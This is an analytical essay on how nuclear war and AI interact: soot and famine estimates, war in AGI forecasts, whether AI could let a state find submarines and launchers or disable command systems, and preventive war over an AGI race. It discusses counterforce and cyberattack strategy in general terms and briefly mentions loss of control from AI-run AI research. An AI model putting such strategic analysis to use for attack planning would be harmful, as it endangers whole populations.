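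Even a war in South Asia could reduce food production in the countries that lead in AI. In an intermediate case with 27 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere, calorie production falls by 30% to 86% in the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and North Korea, but by less than 10% in India, Pakistan and Israel, which are nearer the equator. These figures exclude damage from the bombs. The United States could cope with the smaller cases by feeding people half of the grain it now gives to animals.

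Scientists disagree most about whether the soot would rise high enough to cause severe cooling. University researchers have generally found that it would. Researchers at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, have generally found that severe cooling is unlikely. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* adjusts estimates from the two camps to the same basis and finds that, in the higher one, 68 times as much soot reaches the stratosphere per kiloton exploded.

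Ross thinks institutional interests explain much of this split, since a nuclear winter would make a first strike self-defeating and so undermine part of the case for the weapons the laboratories design. Those interests are a good reason to check the laboratories' work, but they don't show that its fire models are wrong. The National Academies committee did no modelling of its own and did not take a side. It found some of the greatest uncertainty in how modern cities would burn and how people would react. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

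The worst case may also assume too large a war. It has 4,400 weapons, all used on urban targets, while New START let the United States and Russia deploy 3,100 between them. The largest scenario the National Academies propose for future studies has 2,000 warheads, and the committee thinks a state would more likely use about half of its arsenal than all of it.

The famine figures also depend on how people behave. They assume that countries stop trading food and keep using half of their livestock grain as feed. The same models show that after 47 million tonnes of soot there would still be enough food for everyone if people shared it equally worldwide, wasted none and ate the crops now fed to animals. Under those optimistic assumptions, *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?* estimates that food would be sufficient up to about 84 million tonnes of soot, with a 4% chance of exceeding that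 amount if anyone uses a nuclear weapon in war. But countries at war, or afraid of it, might not share food equally, so hundreds of millions of people could starve with much less soot.

The dispute about soot matters most for AI development in countries that are not bombed. In a large exchange, blast and fire would wreck the American AI industry, and perhaps the Chinese one, whatever happened to the climate. Other countries could keep their universities and data centres running and start to rebuild the chip supply, unless there was a nuclear winter, in which case most of them would spend years trying to feed themselves. Australia and New Zealand would probably have the most food, but neither makes advanced chips.

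Any estimate of the delay is guesswork, though the Arizona plant gives a rough minimum for the larger wars. It took five years in peacetime, with every supplier intact. After a large exchange, the suppliers would need rebuilding too, some of them before work on a plant could start, which suggests a delay of at least a decade. A nuclear winter could add most of another decade. A regional war away from Taiwan that produced little soot might cause a delay of a year or less, mostly from lost investment.

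### What AI timelines assume about war

Many of the best-known AI timelines, which forecast when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive, deliberately leave out war. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and told them to assume that nothing seriously disrupted scientific work. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. The forecast depends on that assumption, but people often quote it as a plain prediction.

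The assumption makes little difference if nuclear catastrophe is the only disruption and the median nuclear expert is right about its likelihood. That expert's estimate of 0.25% a year adds up to about 5% by 2047. Even if every such catastrophe ruled out AGI by that date, the 50% chance of AGI would fall only to about 47%. With the upper-quartile expert's estimate of 1% a year, it would fall to about 40%.

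A war over Taiwan is much more likely than a nuclear war, so leaving it out of an AGI forecast matters more. The median nuclear expert puts the chance of an invasion by 2030 at 25%. If we assume that an invasion would delay AGI by five years, this chance moves the average expected date back by 15 months. Pandemics, depressions and strict regulation could also count as disruptions.

The Forecasting Research Institute panel's dates for AGI are conditional only on AGI arriving this century. They therefore allow for a war that delays AGI by ten years, but exclude the worst wars, which would prevent AGI for the rest of the century.

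### A forecast that included war

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did include war in their forecast. They argued that the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 was 0.4%, in an essay for a contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by then at between 10% and 45%. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. To get their figure, they multiplied ten probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold.

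| Condition to be met by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
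| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The first five conditions have a combined probability of about 1.06%, and the five about derailment have one of 38%, which makes the probability of all ten 0.4%. Leaving out war would raise this to 0.57%, so war removes 30% of the probability left by the other nine conditions. The result is so low mainly because of the first five.

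The 70% chance that war does not derail AGI comes from two guesses. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 and a 75% chance that such a war would push AGI past that date, which makes a 30% chance of derailment. They had collected forecasts from prediction markets, polls and superforecasters, and leaned towards about 30% for a Chinese attack on Taiwan and 10% for a global war. They then raised the total because they expected progress towards AGI to give rivals a motive to attack. Nuclear war accounts for only a small part of the 30%, and a Chinese attack on Taiwan accounts for most of the rest. They put the chance of a nuclear war between great powers at 10%, and the chance that it would be severe enough to delay AGI beyond 2043 at 70%, which makes 7%.

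Critics objected to the method more than to any one estimate. Multiplying the probabilities of ten stages almost always gives a small answer, and the stages are not independent, because better algorithms would also make AI cheaper to run and robots easier to control. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had anticipated this objection and replied that each estimate was already conditional on success at the earlier stages. That makes the multiplication valid, but people find it hard to imagine several successes at once and then raise the remaining estimates far enough.

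One critic also noted that the list includes events that could set back AI development but none that could speed it up. The critic proposed three: an international race to AGI, an expensive early AGI that makes scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that floods AI with investment. If each had a 5% chance of bringing about AGI by 2043 when it would otherwise not be built by then, the overall probability would rise from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each, it would still be about 3%. One of the essay's two authors replied that they had not assigned any probability to such events and that doing so was very reasonable.

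The same critic argued that Taiwan would probably matter much less than it did in 2023, because the estimate for war assumes that chip production has already grown massively, with many new plants. The reply conceded that the estimate might follow the existing distribution of plants too closely. As of 2026, the original estimate looks not far off for the near term, since Taiwan is expanding capacity almost as fast as anyone else can build it, though massive growth by the 2040s might be distributed differently.

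AI has advanced much since the essay appeared, which most weakens its first three estimates. The 60% estimate for the algorithms looks low now that models often finish a day's skilled software work. The estimate for running costs relied on a comparison with the brain. Critics already doubted that comparison in 2023, because AI matched people on many vision tests with far less computing power than it implied. Setting the first three conditions to 100% raises the essay's overall estimate from 0.4% to 10%. AGI that does only cognitive work doesn't need robots, and dropping that condition too raises the estimate to 17%.

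Faster progress also weakens the estimate for war. A 40% chance of severe war over 19 years is about 2.7% a year, or only 15% over the six years to the end of 2032. If AGI would otherwise arrive in 2032, a war would also have to delay it by more than ten years to push it past 2043, and a war over Taiwan alone might not do that. So 70% looks too pessimistic for anyone who expects AGI soon, though it is still defensible for someone who expects it around 2042.

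### Whether war could speed AI up

Governments at war spend more and take risks they would refuse in peacetime. The United States tested a nuclear bomb in July 1945, less than seven years after physicists discovered fission in December 1938. A government that saw AI as decisive in war could take over private data centres, waive planning rules for power stations and put the best researchers on one project. Fear of war alone could have much the same effect, without the destruction.

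Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected war to slow AGI research because armies would take chips away from it. That would be true if armies wanted only narrow systems to steer drones or pick out targets. But an army could also use a general model that writes software and plans operations, so military spending could pay for much of the same research.

The United States could build the atomic bomb during a war partly because its factories were out of the enemy's reach and the project did not need parts that only an enemy or a besieged island could supply. A wartime AI project that could not get chips from Taiwan would have to use those already installed. War is therefore most likely to speed up AI if it is limited, far from the chip supply or only threatened. A large nuclear exchange would almost certainly slow AI down, even if the survivors badly wanted to develop it.

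### Who would build AI after a nuclear war

*AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on how rapid AI progress could lead to war, briefly argues that a nuclear war would be unlikely to stop humanity from building dangerous AI, because most people and most technical knowledge would survive. The surviving powers would also be more fearful and hostile, so they would have stronger reasons to rush to build powerful AI and would be less cautious.

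A reader of the essay doubted the last step, arguing that people who had just lived through a technological catastrophe might fear another and take great care to avoid it. The essay's author found this plausible if the catastrophe looked like an accident, but less plausible after a nuclear war. The author thought it somewhat more likely that survivors of a nuclear war would set up a meaningful world government to prevent another. Both said that such a world is very hard to reason about.

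History supports each of them in part. The Second World War led to the United Nations, but also to a nuclear arms race within four years, although everyone had seen at Hiroshima what the weapons could do. That is some reason to expect rivals to keep competing even when they fear the technology.

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks the most important long-run effect of a nuclear war may be its influence on who builds AGI, rather than the small chance of extinction. In an interview quoted in *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*, he contrasts AGI developed in liberal democracies with AGI developed in a dictatorship. Who builds it would depend partly on which countries the bombs had hit. A war between the United States and Russia that spared China could put China in the lead, but the largest war in the table includes attacks on all three countries and on several of America's main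 allies.

Institutions could also get worse in countries that survived. The National Academies expect mass displacement and panic after a nuclear war, and possibly the loss of some civil liberties. A government under emergency rule might build AI in secret and allow no outside testing. Many AI safety researchers now work in the same few cities as the people who build AI, so an attack on those cities could kill members of both groups.

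Survivors would still have open models, because copies sit on computers all over the world, including in countries that no one is likely to attack. They could run these models on whatever chips still worked, but could not train much larger ones until somebody rebuilt the chip plants. The delay would give even countries that wanted to rush years to reflect. How they used the time might depend on what part they thought AI had played in the war. If a false alarm from an AI system had started it, people would have a specific reason to distrust AI, but if they believed they had lost because the enemy's AI was better, they would probably conclude that they needed better AI themselves.

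## Whether AI could let one state disarm another

AI will probably make nuclear weapons easier to find, but disarming a rival requires destroying or intercepting nearly all of its weapons. Most specialists doubt that AI will make this possible against a large and well-run force. The main argument against them is that AI might let one country manufacture satellites, drones and interceptors so cheaply that it could build them faster than a rival could respond. Long before any such attack is possible, governments that fear losing their weapons to one may take precautions that make nuclear war more likely.

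### Why the attacker needs near-perfection

If a country has 10 missile submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 10 is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, assuming the outcomes are independent. In the other 40% of cases, at least one submarine survives, and an American missile submarine carries about 80 warheads.

The table gives the chance of destroying every target in forces of other sizes, again assuming that the outcome for each target is independent of the others. Three targets might represent a country's submarines on patrol in peacetime, and 100 might represent its mobile launchers.

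| Chance of destroying each target | All of 3 | All of 10 | All of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% |

In practice the outcomes would probably be linked. If the attacker used the same sensors and software to find every submarine, one hidden flaw in that system could let them all survive. In the extreme case, where the submarines either all sink or all survive, the attacker has a 95% chance of complete success and a 5% chance of facing retaliation from all 10. Linked outcomes therefore make a perfect strike more likely but make failure much worse.

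The attacker can't be sure of the 95% either, because nobody can rehearse sinking a rival's whole fleet. If there is an even chance that the true figure is 80%, the chance of destroying all 10 independent targets drops to 35%. Nikita Lalwani, in the interview with 80,000 Hours, imagined telling a president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to decide whether to believe it, and then whether to risk American cities by acting on it.

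How close to perfect a disarming strike must be depends partly on politics. Most academic theorists think that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the damage would be so great that destroying the other nine-tenths would hardly matter. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing 20. On that view, AI could change a leader's behaviour well before it made a perfect strike possible.

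### Finding submarines

The sensors that might detect a submerged submarine all pick up a great deal of noise. Sonar listens for machinery, magnetic detectors look for the disturbance caused by a steel hull, and satellite radar may show a faint wake on the surface. AI could combine readings from thousands of sensors and notify a navy of patterns that human analysts miss. Underwater drones could then follow the submarine. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, would add satellites that fire laser pulses into the sea, which might reveal even a stationary submarine down to 200 metres in clear weather. (That depth looks optimistic, since aircraft that map the seabed by laser rarely reach below about 70 metres.)

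Software cannot recover a signal that never reached the sensor. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) explains that setting any detector to miss fewer submarines produces more false alarms, and that the ocean's constantly changing noise limits how far both errors can be reduced. Sonar has improved, but submarines have become so quiet that the distance at which one can hear another seems to be shrinking. Navies therefore rely more on active sonar, which sends out a powerful pulse and listens for the echo. Submarine builders have responded with coatings that absorb the pulse.

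Geography also limits what sensors can do. American submarines can go straight into the open ocean, but Russian and Chinese ones mostly stay near home, in waters such as the Barents Sea and the South China Sea, where aircraft, ships and mines protect them. Stefanick argues that better sensors and drones will help the defender of these waters more than the intruder, because a navy can install and repair them much more easily near its own coast. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to hunt Russian and Chinese submarines, about 50 in 2022 compared with 96 in 1985. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

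The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* describes a more serious threat, a future in which thousands of uncrewed vessels roam the oceans. But most underwater drones have little endurance, and they cannot easily report what they find without revealing themselves. A defender can also jam them, sink them, or mislead them by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

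History partly supports the pessimists. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet navy was slow to respond. But according to Sam Winter-Levy, the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet nuclear force at once.

Small missile-submarine fleets are more vulnerable to a disarming strike. The Australian Naval Institute's *US sea-based nuclear deterrent in a new era* calls submarines the most survivable nuclear force but also the most "brittle", since losing one means losing all its missiles together. Britain has no other nuclear force and normally keeps one submarine on patrol, so an attacker could disarm it by destroying that submarine and hitting the rest in port. Larger powers have more options. One unusual suggestion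 that reached the political scientist James Fearon was to put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy navy could follow.

Some of this may explain why the nuclear experts' median forecast in the 2024 survey did not change when they supposed that submarines had become easier to detect.

### Finding mobile launchers

AI is better suited to finding truck-mounted missile launchers than submarines. The United States probably collects more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides plenty of photographs for training an algorithm to recognise them.

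An attacker can destroy a mobile launcher without knowing its exact location by using nuclear weapons to cover the whole area where it might be. That area grows with the square of the time since the last sighting. A launcher that can drive at 50 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 2,000 square kilometres after half an hour, but within only about 220 after 10 minutes. If a warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres, the attacker needs about 70 warheads in the first case and 8 in the second. Destroying 100 launchers would therefore take about 7,000 warheads or 800, compared with a total American stockpile of about 4,000. Faster tracking could thus reduce the number of warheads needed from more than the stockpile holds to a fraction of it.

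The same calculation shows how easily a defender can respond. Doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area it could be in, and one convincing decoy for every launcher doubles the number of warheads needed. Moving at night or under cloud used to help too, but radar satellites can detect launchers in darkness and through cloud. In a crisis the defender could shoot at the satellites, though the other side might take that as the start of a war.

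Researchers have long disagreed about how easily mobile missile launchers can be tracked and destroyed. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, thought that the size of the American arsenal put China's DF-31 missiles at some risk, but doubted that a planned American radar system could track them continuously. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) found that new technology was making the United States and others better able to attack such forces. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, objects that much of this research greatly underestimates how hard the launchers are to track because it assumes their crews will use them badly.

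### Attacking without warning

Much of the search is unnecessary if the victim doesn't expect an attack. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer study of the same question, Pimpale points out that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons during peacetime. Most submarines are in port and most bombers are on known airfields. The attacker would have to find only a few submarines at sea. With three at sea and a 95% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all rises to 86%.

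To disarm another state, an attacker would have to destroy its nuclear weapons before it could launch them. Missiles fired on a low path from a submarine near the coast can travel 2,000 kilometres in about 10 minutes, while Pimpale estimates that leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and order retaliation. Silos are hard to destroy, but missile accuracy has been improving for decades. A secret American study in 1983 found, under generous assumptions, that the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. Better accuracy also allows smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks that a strike using them might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make leaders more willing to order it.

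A defender can make a surprise attack much less useful by keeping more submarines at sea and more launchers on the road. It can also plan to launch on warning, which costs little but is the most dangerous of these measures. A government that foresees the danger can take all of these measures without advanced AI.

The rival would probably see an attack coming. Pimpale's plan also needs a huge number of interceptors in orbit, and a rival that watched them going up would have little reason to leave its launchers in their garages. Pimpale suggests that an attacker might disguise orbital weapons as, for example, a data centre in space, but the disguise would have to fool every foreign intelligence service for years.

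### Disabling command and control

An attacker could use AI to stop an order to retaliate by locating mobile command posts or aiming weapons at satellites, but Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible use. Anthropic's Mythos model has already discovered software flaws. Pimpale thinks an attacker might confuse a warning system or slow down the people who rely on it, but is unlikely to take over the system outright.

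Nuclear weapons themselves offer little to hack. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib 2025) points out that the first ones contained no computers and that today's are not connected to any network. The systems that carry launch orders are more exposed, but to attack them an intruder would have to stay hidden inside a closely guarded network until the day of the strike. The intruder could not test its malware on the real system, because a test might look like the start of an attack, and a simulation would be only as good as the intruder's knowledge of a very secret target. AI can also help the defender find and repair the same flaws.

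Better software would not help an attacker defeat some parts of a nuclear command system. Certain command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. The United States could spread its communications links across so many satellites that shooting down a few would make little difference. Hays and Mineiro (2024), in *Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications*, quote an American general who asks how many satellites an enemy would have to destroy if there were 400. Fearon suggests enciphering orders with printed tables of random codes. No computer, however powerful, can break such a cipher if each table is used only once.

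The effects of even a successful attack on command systems would wear off as people repaired the systems or found another way to send orders. The attack would mainly give the attacker minutes or hours to hunt for surviving weapons.

States can also arrange to retaliate after their leaders are dead. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister for the commander to open if he or she concludes that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union had a system called Perimeter. In most accounts, it would have given launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no reply from the general staff, though experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. Goldstein and Salib worry that fear of AI could lead states to build systems that launch automatically unless someone sends a coded stop signal at regular intervals.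 Such a system would be a strong deterrent, but a broken transmitter could start a nuclear war.

### Intercepting the missiles that survive

If a first strike had already destroyed most of an arsenal, missile defence would only have to stop what was left. Pimpale considers missile defence the part that makes the rest of the plan workable, because it allows for a few mistakes.

Present defences could not do even this. The United States has 44 interceptors to defend its territory against long-range missiles. Each has a 55% chance of hitting a warhead, by Pimpale's figures. Firing four at each warhead would raise the chance of stopping it to 96%, but the 44 would then cover only 11 warheads, and the chance of stopping all 11 would be about 63%. One surviving submarine could launch 80 warheads. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years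 and might block North Korea's missiles, but certainly not Russia's.

AI could help predict a missile's path and tell real warheads from decoys, and it might design lighter interceptors. But an algorithm that recognises decoys has to be trained on examples, and rivals have good reason to hide their decoys. They could also stage missile tests to feed American sensors misleading data.

The decoy problem is smaller for interceptors in orbit, which would hit a missile in its first few minutes of flight, before it releases any decoys. But the interceptors orbit the Earth, so only a small fraction are near a launch site at any moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, estimates that reliably stopping a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 of them. Pimpale imagines about 100,000, which at that ratio could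 stop roughly 60 such missiles launched together from one place, and fewer of the modern types that finish their first stage of flight sooner. That might be enough after a very good first strike, but not nearly enough if China launched the missiles from its 320 or so new silos on warning of an attack.

Attackers have been designing ways around missile defences since the early 1950s, according to CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*. They can exhaust a defence with extra warheads, attack its radars, or use missiles that change course. They can also use weapons other than missiles. Russia, for example, is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage et al., RAND, 2025), Fearon asks why a state could not smuggle small nuclear weapons into an enemy's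 cities, given how many drugs get through. Ukraine has smuggled armed drones deep into Russia and used them to attack airfields.

Goldstein and Salib mention that a weak state could, as a last resort, threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter. This threat is doubtful, because explosions in a remote place would produce much less soot than burning cities.

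### How fast research becomes hardware

Pimpale and the sceptics disagree mostly about money and time. Pimpale starts from the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to counter each dollar the other spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender will run out of money first. Pimpale argues that by the mid-2030s a country with better AI might build the interceptor for $100,000 while its rival still paid $1 million for each missile.

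Much aerospace spending pays for intellectual work. At Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two companies that launch satellites, research and development takes 28% to 48% of spending, and administration and sales take 21% to 22%. The remaining 31% to 51% goes to making and launching rockets.

These figures seem to support a smaller saving than Pimpale needs. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, the cost of making and launching the interceptors would also have to drop by about 70% to 80%. Pimpale replies that component prices also include a lot of intellectual labor. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Mass production would help too, since each interceptor should cost far less in a run of 100,000 than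 in a run of 44. But a tenfold fall would only bring the $10 million interceptor down to the price of the $1 million missile. Pimpale's example requires a hundredfold fall, and the rival can still add decoys, which are cheaper than missiles.

Time is a separate constraint. AI can speed up design much more than it can speed up building and testing, which limits how far it can speed up a whole project. If a share $s$ of the project's time goes on work that AI can't accelerate, and AI does the rest $k$ times faster, the overall speed-up is

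$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/k}$$

The overall speedup never exceeds $1/s$, however large $k$ gets. A ten-year programme that spends half its time on building and testing will therefore take at least five years. If building and testing take a fifth of the time, the minimum is two years. Pimpale accepts this limit and estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to become able to disarm a rival.

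That is much longer than the United States' present lead over China in AI, which Pimpale puts at about seven months. If the lead stayed that size, China would have AI as good as the United States had at the start of the project less than a third of the way through it. Pimpale's argument therefore depends on the lead growing, which might happen if AI speeds up its own development and laboratories keep their methods secret.

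Recent AI progress makes the design half of the forecast easier to believe. Pimpale expected AI to complete multi-day software tasks independently by the early 2030s, and the models of late 2026 are already close to that. But this progress is little evidence of how quickly anyone could manufacture and launch 100,000 interceptors.

Fearon thinks the delay will persist however good AI gets. Someone still has to build factories and train crews, and that involves thousands of small decisions among people who want different things. Fearon accepts that AI's most important military effect might be a far more efficient arms industry, which is close to Pimpale's view. But he thinks getting one depends more on a country's government and institutions than on its AI. He also doubts that AI could ever reliably estimate whether a disarming strike would work, because there would be no real strikes to check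 the estimate against.

Fearon draws on the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that it may be impossible for any computer to combine sensor data well enough for a disarming strike. Winter-Levy would not go that far. He and Lalwani think deterrence will probably hold, but that this depends on whether AI advances faster than threatened states can adapt. If it does, those states could face temporary "windows of vulnerability".

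AI is most likely to give one state a temporary ability to disarm another where it needs no new hardware. A state could use AI to search satellite pictures it already has, and its rivals might not notice that anything had changed. Covering an ocean with sensors or filling orbits with interceptors would take years, and rivals would see it happening. Mobile launchers would therefore become vulnerable sooner than submarines.

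### What a state that fell behind could still defend

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between Pimpale and the sceptics. It finds a sudden disarming strike too uncertain to be worth the risk, but argues that nuclear weapons mainly give a state time to improve its AI and protect its forces. That time is of little use to a state without an AI industry.

The essay therefore reaches different conclusions for different countries. China could probably keep its deterrent, because it has its own AI and could respond to each American advance. Russia has a much larger arsenal but hardly any advanced AI, so it might decline economically until its government collapsed, somewhat as the Soviet Union did. Smaller nuclear powers would be easier to disarm or to dominate through trade. The leading state might never need to strike. It could make a series of small demands, each too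 minor to justify nuclear war, and use AI to persuade the other side's elites that resistance was hopeless. But nobody knows in advance which demand would provoke a nuclear response.

North Korea is a good reason to doubt that economic decline is enough to make a nuclear-armed state give way. Winter-Levy estimates that the United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times larger, yet they still can't make North Korea concede on matters it cares about. But it depends on China for food and coal, so a state's suppliers may have more influence over it than its enemies do.

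Goldstein and Salib argue that even if deterrence held, it would protect a country that lost the AGI race only at home. The loser could not credibly threaten nuclear war over distant places, and the winner could fight proxy wars there with much better conventional forces. The United States, for example, might not face invasion but could still lose its ability to police the world. If AGI did break deterrence, they think the result would be dangerous whoever had won, because threatened states would take desperate measures before they lost their weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also questions whether the winner could dominate everyone else, and counts nuclear instability among the risks of racing.

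A state might also choose not to use such an advantage. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders thought the public would not accept it.

### Why a false belief can be dangerous

Governments act on what they believe about their forces, and they have little way to check whether AI would let a rival disarm them. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND volume, argues of AGI in general that a state could attack because it fears a rival is close to being able to disarm it, even if a disarming strike is technically impossible. The attack might target the rival's AI programme.

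Russia has already reacted to a threat that did not yet exist. American missile defences have never been able to stop a large Russian attack, but Fearon notes that Russian worry about them seems to have contributed to the development of the Poseidon torpedo. China's nuclear build-up may have similar causes, if Zhang is right about what drove it.

In a false alarm, leaders who trust their submarines to survive can wait to find out whether the attack is real. If they believe the enemy can find the submarines, they may think it prudent to launch on an uncertain warning. Their rival, fearing an early launch, may then have a reason to strike first. Each side could be acting out of fear, even though neither wanted war or could have disarmed the other. Fearon thinks this kind of mutual fear in a crisis is a more likely cause of war than a planned attack by a confident leader.

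Fear of a disarming strike also changes what states do outside a crisis. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that governments are more likely to use AI dangerously in their nuclear forces when they have little confidence in their ability to retaliate. They may let local commanders launch without further orders, or rely on machines to save time. Hiding the weapons better also carries risks, because launchers that drive faster have more accidents and submarines that communicate less are harder to call back from a mistake.

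The leading country would find it difficult to reassure its rivals. To prove that its AI could not find their submarines, it would have to reveal how it searches for them, which would help the rivals hide them. It might also prefer to leave its rivals in doubt, since a country that fears being disarmed may give way in a crisis. Pimpale suggests a treaty limiting satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research, but expects the leading country to see little reason to sign.

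Threatened states can do more to protect themselves. Lalwani recommends that governments search their nuclear systems for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit, which would be worth doing even if AI progress were slow. She also thinks officials should be careful about calling AI a wonder weapon, because their rivals might believe them.

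## Whether the race to AGI could lead to preventive war

A state might start a war over AI if it expected a rival's lead to leave it permanently at the rival's mercy. RAND researchers judged this unlikely. The best reason to agree is that the United States and China can both retaliate with nuclear weapons. The danger would be greater if one country's AI were visibly improving itself, or if governments began to sabotage each other's AI projects and could not agree on limits.

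### Why a promise may not be enough

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there is nearly always some deal that both would have preferred. The political scientist James Fearon, who doubts that AI will make a disarming strike possible, has explained why rational states sometimes fight anyway. Of his explanations, the commitment problem matters most for AI. A state that is about to become much stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a chance.

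Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 a year for the next 20 years. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and each loses 200 in the war. Fighting is then worth 1,000 − 200 = 800 to each side, while an equal split in peace is worth 1,000. But if AI will let one state take everything from next year, the other can get at most 100 by waiting, even if its rival lets it have everything this year, so it does better to fight. The rival would promise an equal split for all 20 years, since it too prefers 1,000 to 800, but by next year it would have no reason to keep its word.

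If war would do 2,000 in damage to each side, as a nuclear war well might, fighting is worth −1,000 to the weaker state, which does better to give in. In this example, it fights only if the damage to it would be less than 900. A commitment problem between nuclear powers should therefore lead to war only if leaders think they can keep the war limited or consider domination about as bad as destruction.

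### When there is no deal, and when leaders miss one

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *AI takeoff and nuclear war* applies this reasoning to an AI takeoff, a period in which AI automates scientific research, and military technology changes very fast. States mostly keep agreements today because they will have to deal with each other again and can punish cheating. A state that got far enough ahead might be able to take control before anyone could punish it.

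Cotton-Barratt uses "fundamental instability" to mean that no peaceful arrangement exists that every side would want to keep. AI might cause this by making retaliation impossible, or by putting one state on course to outmatch all the others with no way to commit itself to restraint. The danger would start before the technology was ready, because a state that expects to lose its ability to retaliate in two years has a reason to attack this year. If new weapons strongly favoured the attacker, even a backward rival could become a threat, so the leading state might also attack to stop it from developing them.

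The other possibility is a "failure to navigate", in which a peaceful arrangement exists but leaders don't reach it. They might hold out for terms they wrongly think they can get, or the arrangement might be too complicated and unfamiliar for them to build enough trust in time. Secrecy makes this worse, because a government can't demonstrate a secret weapon without helping the enemy counter it, so it can't easily convince the enemy to concede. Some leaders might also have private reasons to fight. A dictator now needs the loyalty of soldiers and officials, but one who expects AI to replace them has less need to care whether they want a war.

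If most specialists are right that AI will not let one large nuclear power disarm another, a peaceful arrangement will usually be possible, and the bigger worry is that states will fail to reach one. A state in second place could accept losing the race and still deter an invasion. But its leaders would have to believe this while experts disagreed and the technology changed every few months.

Cotton-Barratt points out that being unsure whether AI raises or lowers the risk of war is not reassuring. The median nuclear expert puts the risk of a nuclear catastrophe at 0.25% a year. If AI is equally likely to multiply or divide that risk by ten, the average of the two outcomes is about 1.3% a year, five times the expert's estimate.

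As one remedy, Cotton-Barratt suggests an early agreement to share power over AI. Sharing only the profits might not satisfy people who value power for its own sake. A trusted AI system might one day arbitrate such treaties, or inspect a rival's laboratories without revealing other secrets. But Cotton-Barratt expects the risk of war to rise before anyone has built such tools or learned to trust them. A temporary pause in AI development could help if governments used it to reach an understanding, but could do harm if some carried on in secret or if progress was more explosive afterwards.

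### Threatening sabotage to keep the peace

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed managing this danger through deterrence. They expected states to threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence, and argued that governments could make deterrence based on these threats stable. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed itself.

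They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research and development done entirely by AI. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal against its critics, arguing that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one and could plausibly lead to everyone losing control of the AI. Rivals and even allies would therefore have good reason to stop it. They would also have the means, because frontier AI depends on huge data centres, laboratories with lax security and a chip supply that a powerful state could block for months or years.

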